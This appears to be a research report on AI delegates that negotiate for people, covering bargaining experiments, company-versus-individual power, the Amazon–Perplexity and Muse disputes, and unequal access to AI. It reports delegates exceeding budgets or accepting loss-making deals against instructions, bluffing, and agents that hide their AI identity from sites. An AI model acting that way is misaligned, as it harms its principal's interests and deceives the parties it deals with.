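The most expensive delegate may not be the best one for the job, which weakens the link between money and results. But this could also help people who can afford to find out which delegate is best. A company that signs thousands of contracts can test every model in every role, then use one for buying and another for selling. A tenant who renews her lease every two years can't run that test, and general rankings would be little help to her.

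### Missed deals and bad deals

People gain the surplus only if their delegates reach a deal. In *Project Deal*, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. That is a large difference, because the average person in the real market took part in about five deals, counting each deal once for its buyer and once for its seller.

A given item was about seven percentage points more likely to sell with Opus, but this is weak evidence of an advantage. If the models were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cut-off. A larger experiment might settle the question.

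Liang and Xu measured both missed gains and outright losses, with each model bargaining against itself. Their baseline models are each company's previous generation.

| Models | Share of the possible surplus achieved | Deals that lost money for one side |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 98.9% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 91.0% | 19.2% |

In nearly one in five negotiations between baseline models, a delegate accepted a deal that lost its principal money, despite instructions to refuse such deals. Two older models that don't reason step by step before answering, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, made almost all of these mistakes. GPT-4o-mini's negotiations ended this way 36% of the time, compared with 3% for the third baseline model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can reason. Most of the mistakes happened because buyers overestimated how much they would earn from the goods.

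Zhu and colleagues saw comparable failures in shopping. The small Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its principal's budget in about 12% of cases, while six of the nine models did so in less than 3%. Overspending was worse when the budget was low, which is when people can least afford it. When the budget was generous, some weak delegates told the seller the budget early, the seller raised its price to match, and the buyer paid more than the retail price. Even without such mistakes, delegates with plenty to spend tended to accept any price within the budget. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest.

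### Why people may not notice

After the trading, Anthropic showed the employees what their delegates had bought and sold in all four markets and asked them to rate the deals. On a fairness scale where 1 meant unfair to one side, 7 meant unfair to the other and 4 was the middle, deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku averaged 4.06. People were slightly more satisfied with deals made by Opus, but the difference of 0.2 points on a seven-point scale could easily be due to chance. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time.

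Anthropic concludes that people with worse delegates might not realise that they are worse off. But the employees may have noticed and not much cared, since someone who wants a toy dog may be happy to pay $12 for it instead of $10. The fairness averages are also hard to interpret, because deals unfair to buyers and deals unfair to sellers could cancel out. With only 28 people, the ranking could have detected only a strong preference.

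Still, such a loss would be hard to notice in ordinary life. A buyer sees the price she paid but not the price a better delegate would have got. The employees saw four sets of results side by side, which almost no real customer does, and they still showed no clear preference. Anthropic estimated the differences of about $2.50 from all 782 deals in its four markets, and someone who makes five deals has little hope of seeing them.

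People who don't notice a loss have no reason to change delegates or complain, so competition between providers may do little to help them. Suppose a woman's delegate negotiates $10,000 of purchases a year and pays 2% too much on each. She loses about $200 a year, though no single purchase looks wrong.

### How stronger delegates win

The stronger delegates in these experiments seem to win mostly by opening with an ambitious price and conceding slowly. When Opus sold the lab-grown ruby, it asked for $60 and let several interested buyers bid the price up. Haiku asked for $40, and a buyer talked it down. In Liang and Xu's games, Gemini 3 Pro asked for 82% to 92% of the surplus in its first offers, and GPT-5.2 held out longer than GPT-5-mini as a seller.

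First offers also predict final prices. Ríos and colleagues had models play 100 games against themselves and found a correlation between the first offer and the final price of about 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The models tended to open with one of a few round figures, such as 50, whatever the item was worth to the seller.

A good negotiator can also trade one term for another. Suppose a car buyer cares much more about the price than the delivery date, while the dealer has a full order book and would like more time. The buyer can accept a later delivery in return for a lower price, and both gain. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested whether models do this in a simulated car sale with ten terms, including price, warranty, colour and trade-in value. In some runs, they gave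 one delegate a ranked list of what the other side wanted.

The delegates understood the list and identified the other side's priorities early in their written reasoning. But the information rarely helped the side that had it. When only the seller knew the buyer's preferences, the buyer did better and the seller did worse, because the seller's delegate tended to give the buyer what it wanted without asking for enough in return. The final terms depended much more on the first price than on what each side valued. Cosentino and colleagues then required the delegates to name something to give and something to ask for before each offer, but the final deals were no better.

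Other models do show some strategy. In Liang and Xu's game, a buyer who expects high demand has a reason to hide it, because the seller would otherwise charge more. Buyers' delegates in this position pretended that demand was low in about 14% of their moves, while delegates that expected low demand almost never pretended that it was high. But the delegates bluffed least when the buyer was in the greatest hurry, which is the reverse of the best strategy in theory.

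Cosentino and colleagues used Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, which are far behind the strongest models of late 2026. Newer delegates may well be better at trading one term for another, which could widen the gap between good and cheap delegates. A cheap delegate can learn to ask for more and concede slowly, and it may not need much else to sell a bike. But a job offer or a lease has many terms, and a delegate that can find good trades among them would have an advantage that is harder to copy.

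### How much depends on the person

Telling a delegate to be tough made little difference in *Project Deal*. One employee wanted his delegate to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", while another did not want his colleagues to see him as a haggler. Delegates with aggressive instructions were not significantly more likely to sell an item and did not pay less when buying. Their items sold for about $6 more, but their owners had named asking prices about $26 higher, which explained almost all of the difference. In *Project Swap*, a later experiment with books, Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again the model mattered more than the instructions.

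Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) gave everyone the same model and let people write the instructions for their own delegates. According to Liang and Xu, the differences between people grew under delegation. Imas, Lee and Misra found that people's demographic characteristics and the way they wrote instructions affected how well their delegates did, which Anthropic acknowledges is in tension with *Project Deal*.

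The two results are easier to reconcile if we separate how a delegate bargains from the facts and limits its principal gives it. Anthropic tested whether asking for aggressive bargaining helped, and corrected for the asking price. But the person also chooses the asking price. Someone who knows what a used bike sells for, or who is confident enough to ask for $75, gives the delegate a better starting point than someone who would be happy with $40. Some of the aggressive sellers may have had better things to sell, so the $6 is not a clean measure of how much a better starting point helps.

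Liang and Xu find that instructions about how patient a delegate should be also have a strong effect. In their game, a deal loses value with every round of delay, and both delegates know how quickly it does so for each side. In negotiations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, buyers took about 67% of the surplus when the buyer was patient and the seller was in a hurry, and about 26% when the buyer was in a hurry. Choosing a better model shifted the shares by about 17 points at most. Across the whole experiment, the design could explain only about 15% of the variation in shares, and patience accounted for 90% of that explained variation.

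A person's patience depends partly on her circumstances, such as how soon she has to leave her flat. But delegates can finish a few rounds in seconds, so she could tell hers to bargain as if she had months. The best patience setting varied with the role and the model, so people who know how to choose it, or have someone to ask, would gain the most. In these experiments, the opposing delegate was also given the patience figure and treated it as true. In a real negotiation it would have to estimate the figure, and bluffing might work less well once everyone did it.

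Strong delegates also make mistakes when they know too little. One employee's delegate bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

### Does the gap matter, or the level?

A person may lose because her delegate is worse than the other side's, or because it is bad in absolute terms. The difference matters for policy because, if only absolute quality mattered, improving the cheapest delegates would solve the problem even if the best ones stayed far ahead.

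The division of the surplus depends mostly on the gap between the two delegates. In *Project Deal*, Opus raised the price by $2.68 as a seller and lowered it by $2.45 as a buyer, compared with Haiku. If both people moved from Haiku to Opus, the price would rise by only 23 cents, assuming the two effects add up, as Anthropic does in its estimates. Liang and Xu tested matched pairs directly. Moving both sides from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2 reduced the buyer's share from 41.9% to 37.9%, a smaller shift than most of those from upgrading one side alone.

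Each person may therefore have to keep paying for upgrades just to keep the same share of the surplus. Each side gains by upgrading whether or not the other does, but once both have upgraded, they divide the surplus much as before. Upgrading may still be worthwhile if it increases the total surplus, but it hardly did so for two models that were already good. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini achieved about as much of the possible surplus when paired with each other as each did when paired with itself.

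A delegate's absolute capability matters for avoiding mistakes. Baseline models accepted loss-making deals and left 9% of the surplus unclaimed even when both sides had the same weak model, so a capability gap can't explain these losses. The losses shrink quickly as models improve. Mid-tier models almost never accepted a loss-making deal, and the models that did so most often are now old.

People with cheap delegates will probably suffer fewer disasters over time but still get a smaller share than people with the best ones. Nobody has shown how large this loss will be. It might shrink, because haggling over a single price leaves little room for skill, and a good cheap delegate could soon do it nearly as well as any other. Or it might grow as the strongest delegates learn to trade many terms at once.

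There is another reason to expect better delegates to produce less equal deals. Liang and Xu compared their models' deals with those that perfectly rational bargainers would reach. When the buyer was in a great hurry and the seller was not, the buyer would get about 13% of the surplus in theory but got 40% with the models. When the seller was in a hurry, the buyer would get about 91% in theory but got 71%. Today's models split the surplus more evenly than theory predicts, so if future models come closer to the theory, the side that can wait longer will take more of the surplus, even when both sides have the same delegate.

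### Is a weak delegate better than none?

None of these experiments compared a weak delegate with a person bargaining for themselves. *Project Deal* had no market in which employees did their own bargaining, and the simulations had AI on both sides. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of AI advisers, coaches and delegates in negotiations between several parties, notes that nearly all the evidence on people working with AI comes from tasks that one person does alone. Experiments in which one person's use of AI changes what others can get are still rare.

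Some indirect evidence favours delegates. Liang and Xu report that Kirshner and colleagues (2026) found AI delegates put more weight on reaching agreement than people did. This raises the total gain but may increase inequality, since a delegate that puts too much weight on a deal will concede more to get one. In *Project Deal*, 46% of the employees said they would pay for a similar service, but they were volunteers at an AI company trading with colleagues for small sums, and Anthropic has since replaced both models. They might be less enthusiastic about dealing with a used-car company that had tuned its delegate to get the most out of them.

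A weak delegate is most useful for deals its principal would otherwise never make, because almost any gain is better than doing nothing. If a broken bike has been in the garage for three years, selling it for $38 is better than keeping it, even though a stronger delegate would have got $65. The same is true of a subscription nobody has had time to cancel or a bill nobody has challenged.

For purchases that a person would have made anyway, such as a car or a home, a weak delegate helps her only if it gets a better deal than she would have got herself, and it may not. Most adults would refuse to pay more than the price on the label, but some of Zhu and colleagues' delegates paid more. Rare mistakes can outweigh many small gains. If a delegate buys four lamps for $6 less than each is worth to her, then pays $60 for a fifth that is worth $30 to her, she ends up $6 worse off than if she had bought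 nothing.

Ordinary software could prevent many of these losses by blocking any purchase above the buyer's limit, however persuasive the seller's delegate is. Liang and Xu recommend such automatic checks for weaker models. A check like this would have stopped the delegates that overspent their budgets, but not those that told the seller how much they had to spend. It also works better for buying a lamp than for negotiating a lease. A tenant can easily set a maximum rent, but she may not know in advance how much the option to leave after six months is worth to her, and a check can't enforce a limit she hasn't thought of.

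## Could individuals' delegates hold their own against those of companies and states?

Many of a person's most important dealings are with organisations. A tenant may rent from a company that owns four hundred flats, argue with an insurer about a claim and chase the tax office for a refund. Jan Kulveit, who helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks her delegate would usually lose to theirs. He raised the question in his reply to Greenblatt's post and gave this answer within days.

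### Kulveit's argument

For illustration, Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, gives people 60% of the world's agency (roughly, the ability to pursue goals and get results) and companies and states 20% each. If only people had delegates, their share would grow. But given how much money is going into AI, he thinks it would be strange if ordinary people had loyal delegates while AI companies and the US government had none. He expects everyone to have delegates, possibly with a minimum standard for every citizen, but those who pay for more compute to have far more powerful ones.

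People could become more capable and still lose influence. In Kulveit's illustration, if delegates doubled what each person can do but multiplied what companies and states can do by five, people's share of influence would fall from 60% to 37.5%.

Large companies can already hire better lawyers than their customers can, and Kulveit thinks delegates would make this imbalance of power worse. Today both sides rely on human reasoning. In many disputes, the company's reasoning is only as good as that of the best person working on the case, and a determined customer can sometimes outwit that person. Once AI does the reasoning, the company can buy much more of it than the customer can, and that limit disappears.

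AI would also remove a weakness of companies, whose knowledge is scattered across staff who lose information and hold up each other's decisions. A company's delegates could share everything at once. Kulveit would bet that it is easier to "upload Google" than to upload a person. A company already has written procedures and fairly simple goals, while much of what a person wants is in her head. The delegates in Anthropic's book market were held back mostly by not knowing enough about what the people they represented wanted.

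Kulveit thinks companies would keep an advantage even if they were limited to delegates no better than an individual's, because they could run more of them, all working towards one goal. Individuals' delegates serve people who want different things, so they would have to agree before they could act together. He still wants people to have delegates, because the alternative is a world in which only companies and states have them.

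### How much would extra compute help?

The least certain step in this argument is the claim that more compute leads to better outcomes. Kulveit himself calls this "not clear" and says it would be good to have a theory of how differences in cognitive power affect the outcomes parties can reach. His research group, ACS, tried to study this by having AI systems bargain with each other, but cut the work to almost nothing for lack of funding. The negotiation experiments in the previous section fill part of the gap, but they mostly compare models a generation or a size apart, so they don't show what happens when one side has a thousand times more compute.

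Extra thinking helps a delegate only if it can lead to a better move or argument. Even a supercomputer can't beat a careful player at noughts and crosses, but in chess a much stronger player nearly always wins. Many everyday disputes are closer to noughts and crosses. If a company has charged a customer twice, a cheap delegate can attach the bank statement and quote the refund policy, and the company's delegate has no good reply. Extra thinking could help more in a dispute about whether an illness began before an insurance policy did, because there is more to find.

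Kulveit's comparison with human brains also leaves out time. A company's staff may be no cleverer than its customer today, but there are thousands of them and she has only a few free evenings. If an insurer sends her 600 pages of records, she will probably never read them, while her delegate could read them in minutes. AI therefore removes a limit on individuals' time as well as a limit on companies. Individuals would do better than they do now in disputes that depend on hours of routine work, but worse in those that depend on exceptional reasoning.

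A company also has to decide how much compute a dispute is worth, since nobody would spend $100 on compute to win a $60 argument. But a company with 50,000 such arguments a year has $3 million at stake, so it could spend $100,000 on finding the best way to handle them, or $2 per argument. For a customer with only one argument, the same research would cost far more than the $60 at stake.

Krier expects delegates to become so cheap that such differences stop mattering much, and he points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. But a billionaire's lawyers are much better than most people's. Delegates would be like phones if the best model soon became good enough for nearly every dispute, and like lawyers if people could always gain by paying for more.

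### Advantages that come from playing often

Organisations had an advantage over individuals in court long before AI. In his 1974 essay *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, the American legal scholar Marc Galanter argued that much of this advantage had little to do with the skill of their lawyers. Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer, in *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?*, describe the essay as perhaps the most influential article ever published on law and society. Galanter explained in *Afterword* that he began with the parties and how they use the courts, instead of with the rules. He called parties who go to court only occasionally, such as a tenant suing for her deposit, "one-shotters". "Repeat players", such as a landlord with four hundred flats, fight many similar cases over time.

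A good delegate would remove some of the repeat player's advantages and leave others almost untouched.

| Advantage of the repeat player | Example | What a good delegate changes |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | The landlord's lawyer has handled hundreds of deposit cases | Removes most of the advantage |
| Preparing in advance | The landlord wrote the lease and photographed the flat | Helps the tenant keep her own records, but she may still have to accept the lease |
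| Informal contacts | The landlord's lawyer knows the court staff | Changes little |
| Reputation | Tenants know that the landlord never settles early | Changes little, since she will probably never sue again |
| Playing the odds | The landlord can afford to lose some cases | Changes little unless tenants share the risk |
| Playing for rules | The landlord settles weak cases and appeals strong ones to win a useful precedent | Changes little unless tenants act together |

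Being able to risk a loss can be worth a lot of money. Suppose a tenant has an even chance of winning $10,000, so her claim is worth $5,000 on average. She owes rent next week and can't risk getting nothing, so she accepts a $4,000 settlement. Her delegate may calculate the odds perfectly and still advise her to settle. A landlord who settles 200 such claims saves about $200,000 compared with fighting them all.

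Repeat players' efforts to shape legal rules affect people who never go to court. A repeat player cares how a judgment will affect its future cases, so it may pay generously to settle a case that could set a bad precedent. The one-shotter, who has no future cases to consider, has no reason to refuse the money. Over time, the cases that produce rules are disproportionately those that the repeat player wanted to fight.

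Studies of American courts broadly fit Galanter's prediction. *Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts* summarises them as finding that governments have generally been more successful than businesses, and businesses more so than individuals. This doesn't prove that experience is the reason, since governments may bring stronger cases or have more money. *A Classic at 25*, a commentary on Galanter's essay and the research it inspired, objects that nobody had yet shown that repeat playing is important to litigation. If the advantage comes from better legal work instead, individuals could benefit, because delegates could supply that work cheaply.

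Advicenow's *Why the "haves" come out ahead*, a summary of Galanter's essay, notes that he also asked whether the "have-nots" could change the system by acting together. AI delegates offer a new way to do this, because the company that provides them could be a repeat player. A provider whose delegates handle 50,000 deposit disputes would learn which arguments work against which landlords. It could spread the cost of research as a large company does, build a reputation for not backing down, and fund an appeal that no single tenant would pay for.

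But the provider would have interests of its own. It might also sell services to landlords, or prefer a quick settlement to an expensive appeal that would mostly help other people. The tenant would benefit from her provider's experience only to the extent that the provider used it on her behalf.

### Bargaining groups formed by delegates

Krier thinks delegates could solve one of the problems Kulveit sees for individuals, the difficulty of acting together. A single person in a poor neighbourhood has little bargaining power against a polluting factory, and organising the neighbours takes months of meetings. Krier imagines the delegates of 10,000 residents seeing the factory's proposal, forming a coalition almost instantly and naming a single price for accepting the pollution. He calls this a digital union.

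Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, have similar hopes for people's dealings with online platforms. They think many online harms persist because individuals lack the time, information or ability to coordinate a response. Delegates could notice that thousands of users have the same complaint, compare the terms of rival services and help those users leave together. They could also give ordinary people the kind of help that lawyers, brokers and personal assistants now give mostly to the wealthy. Pattison and colleagues warn that groups of delegates may collude or fail together.

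Both accounts are convincing about the effort of finding people and exchanging messages. A tenant's delegate could contact every other tenant in the building in a second, and they might all discover that the boiler fails every January. But some disagreements remain after people have talked. One tenant wants a new boiler, another wants lower rent and would put up with the cold, and a third is moving out in March. Delegates can search thousands of possible compromises and may find one that all three prefer to acting alone, but such a compromise may not exist.

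People may also exaggerate. Krier proposes that homeowners facing a developer should each privately enter the lowest sum they would accept, and that software should turn these figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. He thinks nobody would gain by asking for too much, because everyone would receive the same price, but sometimes a homeowner could. Suppose three homeowners would accept $5,000, $8,000 and $20,000. If all of them must agree, the developer has to pay each $20,000, or $60,000 in total. If the third asks for $30,000 instead, the total rises to $90,000. If the developer is willing to pay $100,000, the third homeowner gains $10,000 by exaggerating.

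Krier proposes that people who do this repeatedly lose voting weight or pay a tax on the price they claim. A group could also drop the requirement that everyone agree. If a factory needed the consent of only 8,000 of the 10,000 residents, it could ignore the highest demands, and no single resident could hold up the deal. But up to 2,000 people might then have to live with the smoke for less money than they would have accepted.

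A group must also stay united after it has set its price. The factory could privately offer 500 residents a little more to settle separately, and delegates loyal to those residents as individuals might recommend accepting. A company's delegates don't face this problem because they all have the same principal. Individuals' delegates could reduce the problem by signing binding agreements at the start, if people trust them to do so and the courts enforce the agreements. Competition law may also be an obstacle, since sellers who agree on a price can look like a cartel.

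### What can a group bargain with if its members own little?

A bargaining group pools what its members have, so coordination alone doesn't help people who have nothing the other side wants. In the factory's case, the outcome depends almost entirely on who has the legal right to decide about the air.

Suppose it would cost the factory $2 million to build its new chimney somewhere else. If the residents have the right to refuse, the factory would pay them up to $2 million, or $200 each, however poor they are. If the factory has the right to pollute, the residents must pay it at least $2 million to build elsewhere. If they can spare only $50 each, they would raise $500,000, and the factory would build the chimney as planned. The residents do worse in the second case even though the delegates are the same. Krier accepts that bargaining can't settle who starts with which right, and he leaves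 that to existing law and democratic politics.

A town's right to refuse pollution is worth less when another town would accept it for less money. Krier notes that a multinational polluter is more likely to get away with building in a Brazilian favela than in the Hamptons. Delegates might make this worse, because a factory's delegate could ask thousands of towns for their price in one afternoon. Residents would then need to organize with those of every other poor town, and some of those towns may badly need the money.

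People who own little have traditionally gained bargaining power from being able to withhold their work. A strike hurts an employer who can't replace the strikers, so it loses most of its force if AI can do their jobs. Better coordination would help warehouse workers today but might do almost nothing for them once their employer had automated the warehouse.

People can also withhold their business as a group. For example, 10,000 households that each pay $60 a month for internet access together spend $7.2 million a year, and a provider might cut its prices to win or keep them all. This works only if they have another provider to switch to and still have incomes to spend.

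People who own little also keep their votes, and delegates could help them agree on what to demand in return for them. Of the things a poor group can bargain with, votes seem the most likely to keep their value as work is automated, as long as elections still decide who governs.

### Amazon's fight over shoppers' delegates

A delegate is also of little use if the other side refuses to deal with it. The best-documented dispute of this kind so far is between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI start-up whose web browser, Comet, includes an AI assistant that can shop for its user. Perplexity chose not to label the assistant's visits as coming from an AI agent. Such a label would have allowed Amazon to block them.

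Before Perplexity released its Comet assistant, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the assistant could not enter Amazon's store. In October 2025, Kaba wrote on Amazon's behalf in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025) that Perplexity must stop using agents to "covertly intrude" on Amazon's websites. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a rival product that undermined its advertising and upselling.

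In March 2026, a federal judge in California said the case was close but sided with Amazon. She ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out and to destroy the data they had collected, though an appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case. She relied on a ruling that Facebook won in 2016 against Power Ventures, a small company that let people see their contacts from several social networks on one page. Facebook's victory thus helped another platform a decade later, much as Galanter would expect.

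Amazon then lost on appeal. In August, Judge Milan Smith (2026) wrote in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. He worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges, and thought that blocking the assistant would reduce consumer choice. But he limited the ruling to the facts of the case and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

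Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but on 10 September the court left it in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint, in which it relied on contract law instead of hacking law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

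Amazon had also begun blocking Meta's Muse on 20 September, less than two weeks after Muse's launch. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that Muse was breaking conditions the shoppers had agreed to. Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, citing security, privacy and transparency. Amazon objected that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see people's passwords or payment methods.

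Some of Amazon's objections are reasonable, since a shop has good reason to want to know whether it is dealing with a customer or a program. But a ban isn't the only way to meet them. On 21 October, Walmart announced that it would admit outside agents, each with its own profile in the customer's account and a spending limit that the customer sets (International Business Times, *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents*, 2026). *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (Goswami, 2026) attributes the split to commercial interests, since retailers like Amazon want to keep human shoppers on their pages to sell their attention to advertisers and suggest extra purchases. Shopify, which runs online shops for other businesses, let Muse in.

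Perplexity has gained most from the case so far because it can keep offering its assistant for now, and Comet's users have gained too. Muse's users lost, and in early December Amazon was still turning away outside agents and steering shoppers towards its own. A shop's own agent may be convenient, but it has a conflict of interest when its user would be better off buying elsewhere.

None of the shoppers was a party to the case. They benefited because a start-up with money and lawyers happened to want what they wanted. Amazon could afford to lose twice and try again under a different law. Muse comes from one of the richest companies in the world, yet Amazon shut it out within two weeks. A better delegate would not have changed that, because the dispute was over whether it was allowed into the shop.

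### The state as rival and safeguard

The state is sometimes the opponent, for example when a tax office rejects a return or a benefits office stops a payment. A delegate could help a lot in these disputes, because many depend on forms, deadlines and rules that few people have time to read. But the state can demand records that a citizen can't demand in return, and it could refuse applications from delegates, as Amazon refuses their orders.

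The state also decides what private delegates may do. Krier wants it to set firm limits, so that no delegate can help its principal commit fraud or obtain materials for a bioweapon, and he thinks it must forbid actions that could cause catastrophes. Few people would object to that, but the same abilities can serve good and bad ends. A delegate that is excellent at finding flaws in software could protect its principal's bank account or steal from someone else's. If a government banned such abilities for everyone but itself, its own delegates would be stronger than any that a citizen or company could have.

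A limit of this kind could still make private influence more equal, because it would restrain the landlord's expensive delegate but not the tenant's cheap one. Once cheap delegates became good enough to reach the limit, it would restrain both, and both would fall further behind the state. Large companies might also persuade the government to exempt them, and then the limit would bind only people like the tenant.

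Despite these dangers, Kulveit's best guess is that individuals need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens. He thinks loyal delegates are not enough, because they leave each person to face stronger and better coordinated organisations. A state can ban an unfair clause from every lease at once, for example, which no single delegate can do.

His earlier paper *Gradual Disempowerment* gives a reason to doubt this remedy. It argues that states will care less about citizens whose work and taxes they no longer need. Citizens would need strong delegates to keep the state on their side, and they would need the state to keep their delegates strong. This could work if they started with strong enough delegates and enough state support, but losing either could lead to losing the other.

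Krier points out that courts can enforce a contract between a factory and its neighbours, but nobody outside the state can force a government to keep its promises. He thinks public records of delegates' deals and automated audits of officials would make abuses harder to hide. But an audit helps only if judges or voters can still act on what it finds. Krier wants a leaner state that enforces contracts and basic rights while delegates bargain over most other things. Kulveit's argument requires a state that actively protects individuals, because he expects them to lose much of that bargaining.

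The dispute over shopping shows what such protection might involve. Pattison and colleagues propose that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through a delegate. Delegates would have to identify themselves. Platforms would have to disclose how they treat delegates, and could restrict them only to prevent a concrete harm and by the least restrictive means that works. Under such rules, Amazon could require Muse to identify itself and limit how fast it browses, but would probably have to justify blocking it entirely. Muse would then have less reason to hide, since identifying itself would no longer make it so easy to block.

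## Who can use capable delegates today, and is the gap closing?

In late 2026, few people have a delegate that could compete with a company's. A quarter of the world is offline, more than four in five people of working age go months without using AI, and most of those who do use it have a free chatbot. The gap between them and the heaviest users is growing on some measures and shrinking on others.

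### Who is online and who uses AI

ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people use the internet and 2 billion do not. In high-income countries 93% of people are online, compared with 32% in low-income countries. Lack of network coverage explains little of this gap, because 97% of people live within reach of at least a 3G network. Cost matters more, since a mobile data plan in the least developed countries typically costs 6.1% of average income, about three times the usual affordability target. In low-income countries, only 57% of people aged ten or over own a mobile phone.

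A delegate runs in a data centre and mostly exchanges text with the person it represents, so a cheap phone on a slow network might be enough to use one. But someone who has no phone or can't afford data can't use one.

Microsoft estimates how many working-age people used a generative AI product at least once in a given period. It uses data that its own software collects, adjusted for countries where other systems are more common. The 2025 figures come from Microsoft (2026) and the early 2026 figures from a later Microsoft report (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the second-quarter figures in *微软报告* (2026).

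| Period | World | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 |
| January to March 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 |
| April to June 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 |

The gap in AI use between the richer North and the South grew by more than a quarter in about a year, measured in percentage points. Use rose by about a quarter in both groups, so people in the North remained about 1.75 times as likely to use AI. If the South keeps adding three points a year, it will reach the North's present level in about four years. Growth may be a little faster than the table shows, because Microsoft switched from half-year to quarterly periods, and a shorter period includes fewer occasional users.

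Individual countries differ much more than these averages do. In early 2026, 70% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used AI. In the United States, 33% did in the second quarter. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* put some of the least developed countries below 10% in 2025.

Using AI once in three months is very different from having a delegate. In July 2026, Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million paying subscribers, or about one subscriber for every eighteen weekly users. Axios described the people running coding agents as "a fraction of that fraction". Nearly half of American adults used chatbots, most commonly to look things up. Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, which both launched in September, have probably increased the number of people with a delegate.

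### What different sums of money buy

The table below shows what OpenAI's customers and its own researchers get for their money. The Plus and Pro prices are from late 2025, and the yearly figure for a researcher assumes 250 working days.

| User | Price | Cost per year | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free ChatGPT user | $0 | $0 | A chatbot, with limits on the newest model |
| ChatGPT Plus subscriber | $20 a month | $240 | More advanced tools, such as one that researches a topic and writes a report |
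| Subscriber to the cheapest plan that included Dots at launch | $100 a month | $1,200 | Delegates that keep working after the user has left |
| ChatGPT Pro subscriber | $200 a month | $2,400 | OpenAI's most advanced public models |
| Median OpenAI researcher, October 2026 | $2,400 a day | About $600,000 | Several AI agents working in parallel |

The researchers' figure comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The median researcher's AI use in one day is worth as much as a Pro subscriber pays in a year, or a Plus subscriber in ten years. The amount is rising fast. Fortune (2026) reported a median of just over $600 a day for mid-August. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents worked an average of 5.7 eight-hour shifts per researcher each day, and more than two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at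 their daily peak.

OpenAI calculated these sums at the list prices it charges other companies, so its own costs are lower. A subscriber who pays a flat fee may also get more for the money than list prices imply, so the real gap is probably smaller than the table suggests. Few people have any use for $2,400 of AI a day. A tenant with one lease might need a few hours of a delegate's work a year, whereas the researchers' agents write code and run experiments all day. But the figure shows how much an organisation will spend when the work is valuable enough, and an insurer with 50,000 disputed claims could also decide that heavy spending is worthwhile.

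*Artificial Intelligence for the few*, an essay on unequal access, compares subscription prices with incomes. It borrows a rule from broadband policy that a service is affordable if it costs at most 2% of average income. By that rule, ChatGPT Plus is affordable only where average income is at least $12,000 a year, and ChatGPT Pro only where it is at least $120,000, which no country reaches. In Uganda, Tanzania, Pakistan and Haiti, a year of Pro costs more than the average person's annual income. Within the United States, only the top fifth of earners can afford Pro, and the bottom tenth can't afford even Plus.

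The 2% rule is strict for something that might do part of a lawyer's or an accountant's job. The $500 a year that the man in Houston saved with Muse would have covered the cost of Plus twice over. But the savings depend on what the principal spends. Someone with no subscriptions to cancel and no insurance to renegotiate saves little, and the $20 monthly fee is a larger share of their income.

### Gaps that money does not close

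Some delegates are not for sale to ordinary people at any price. In November 2026, Anthropic released its strongest public model in two versions (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can pay for Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions. The extra restrictions on Fable make no difference to a rent negotiation, but they do matter for security. An approved company can use Mythos to search its own software for flaws, while a person who wants to check the apps on her phone has to use Fable.

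New models also tend to reach some customers before others. Axios reported that OpenAI first offered Sol, a model for long coding and research tasks, to trusted partners and selected organisations.

Governments can cut off access to a model. In June 2026, the United States used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Fable was offline worldwide for nearly three weeks. A shopkeeper in Nairobi, with no vote in the United States, would have had to switch her delegate from Fable to a weaker model partway through any negotiation under way, however much she paid.

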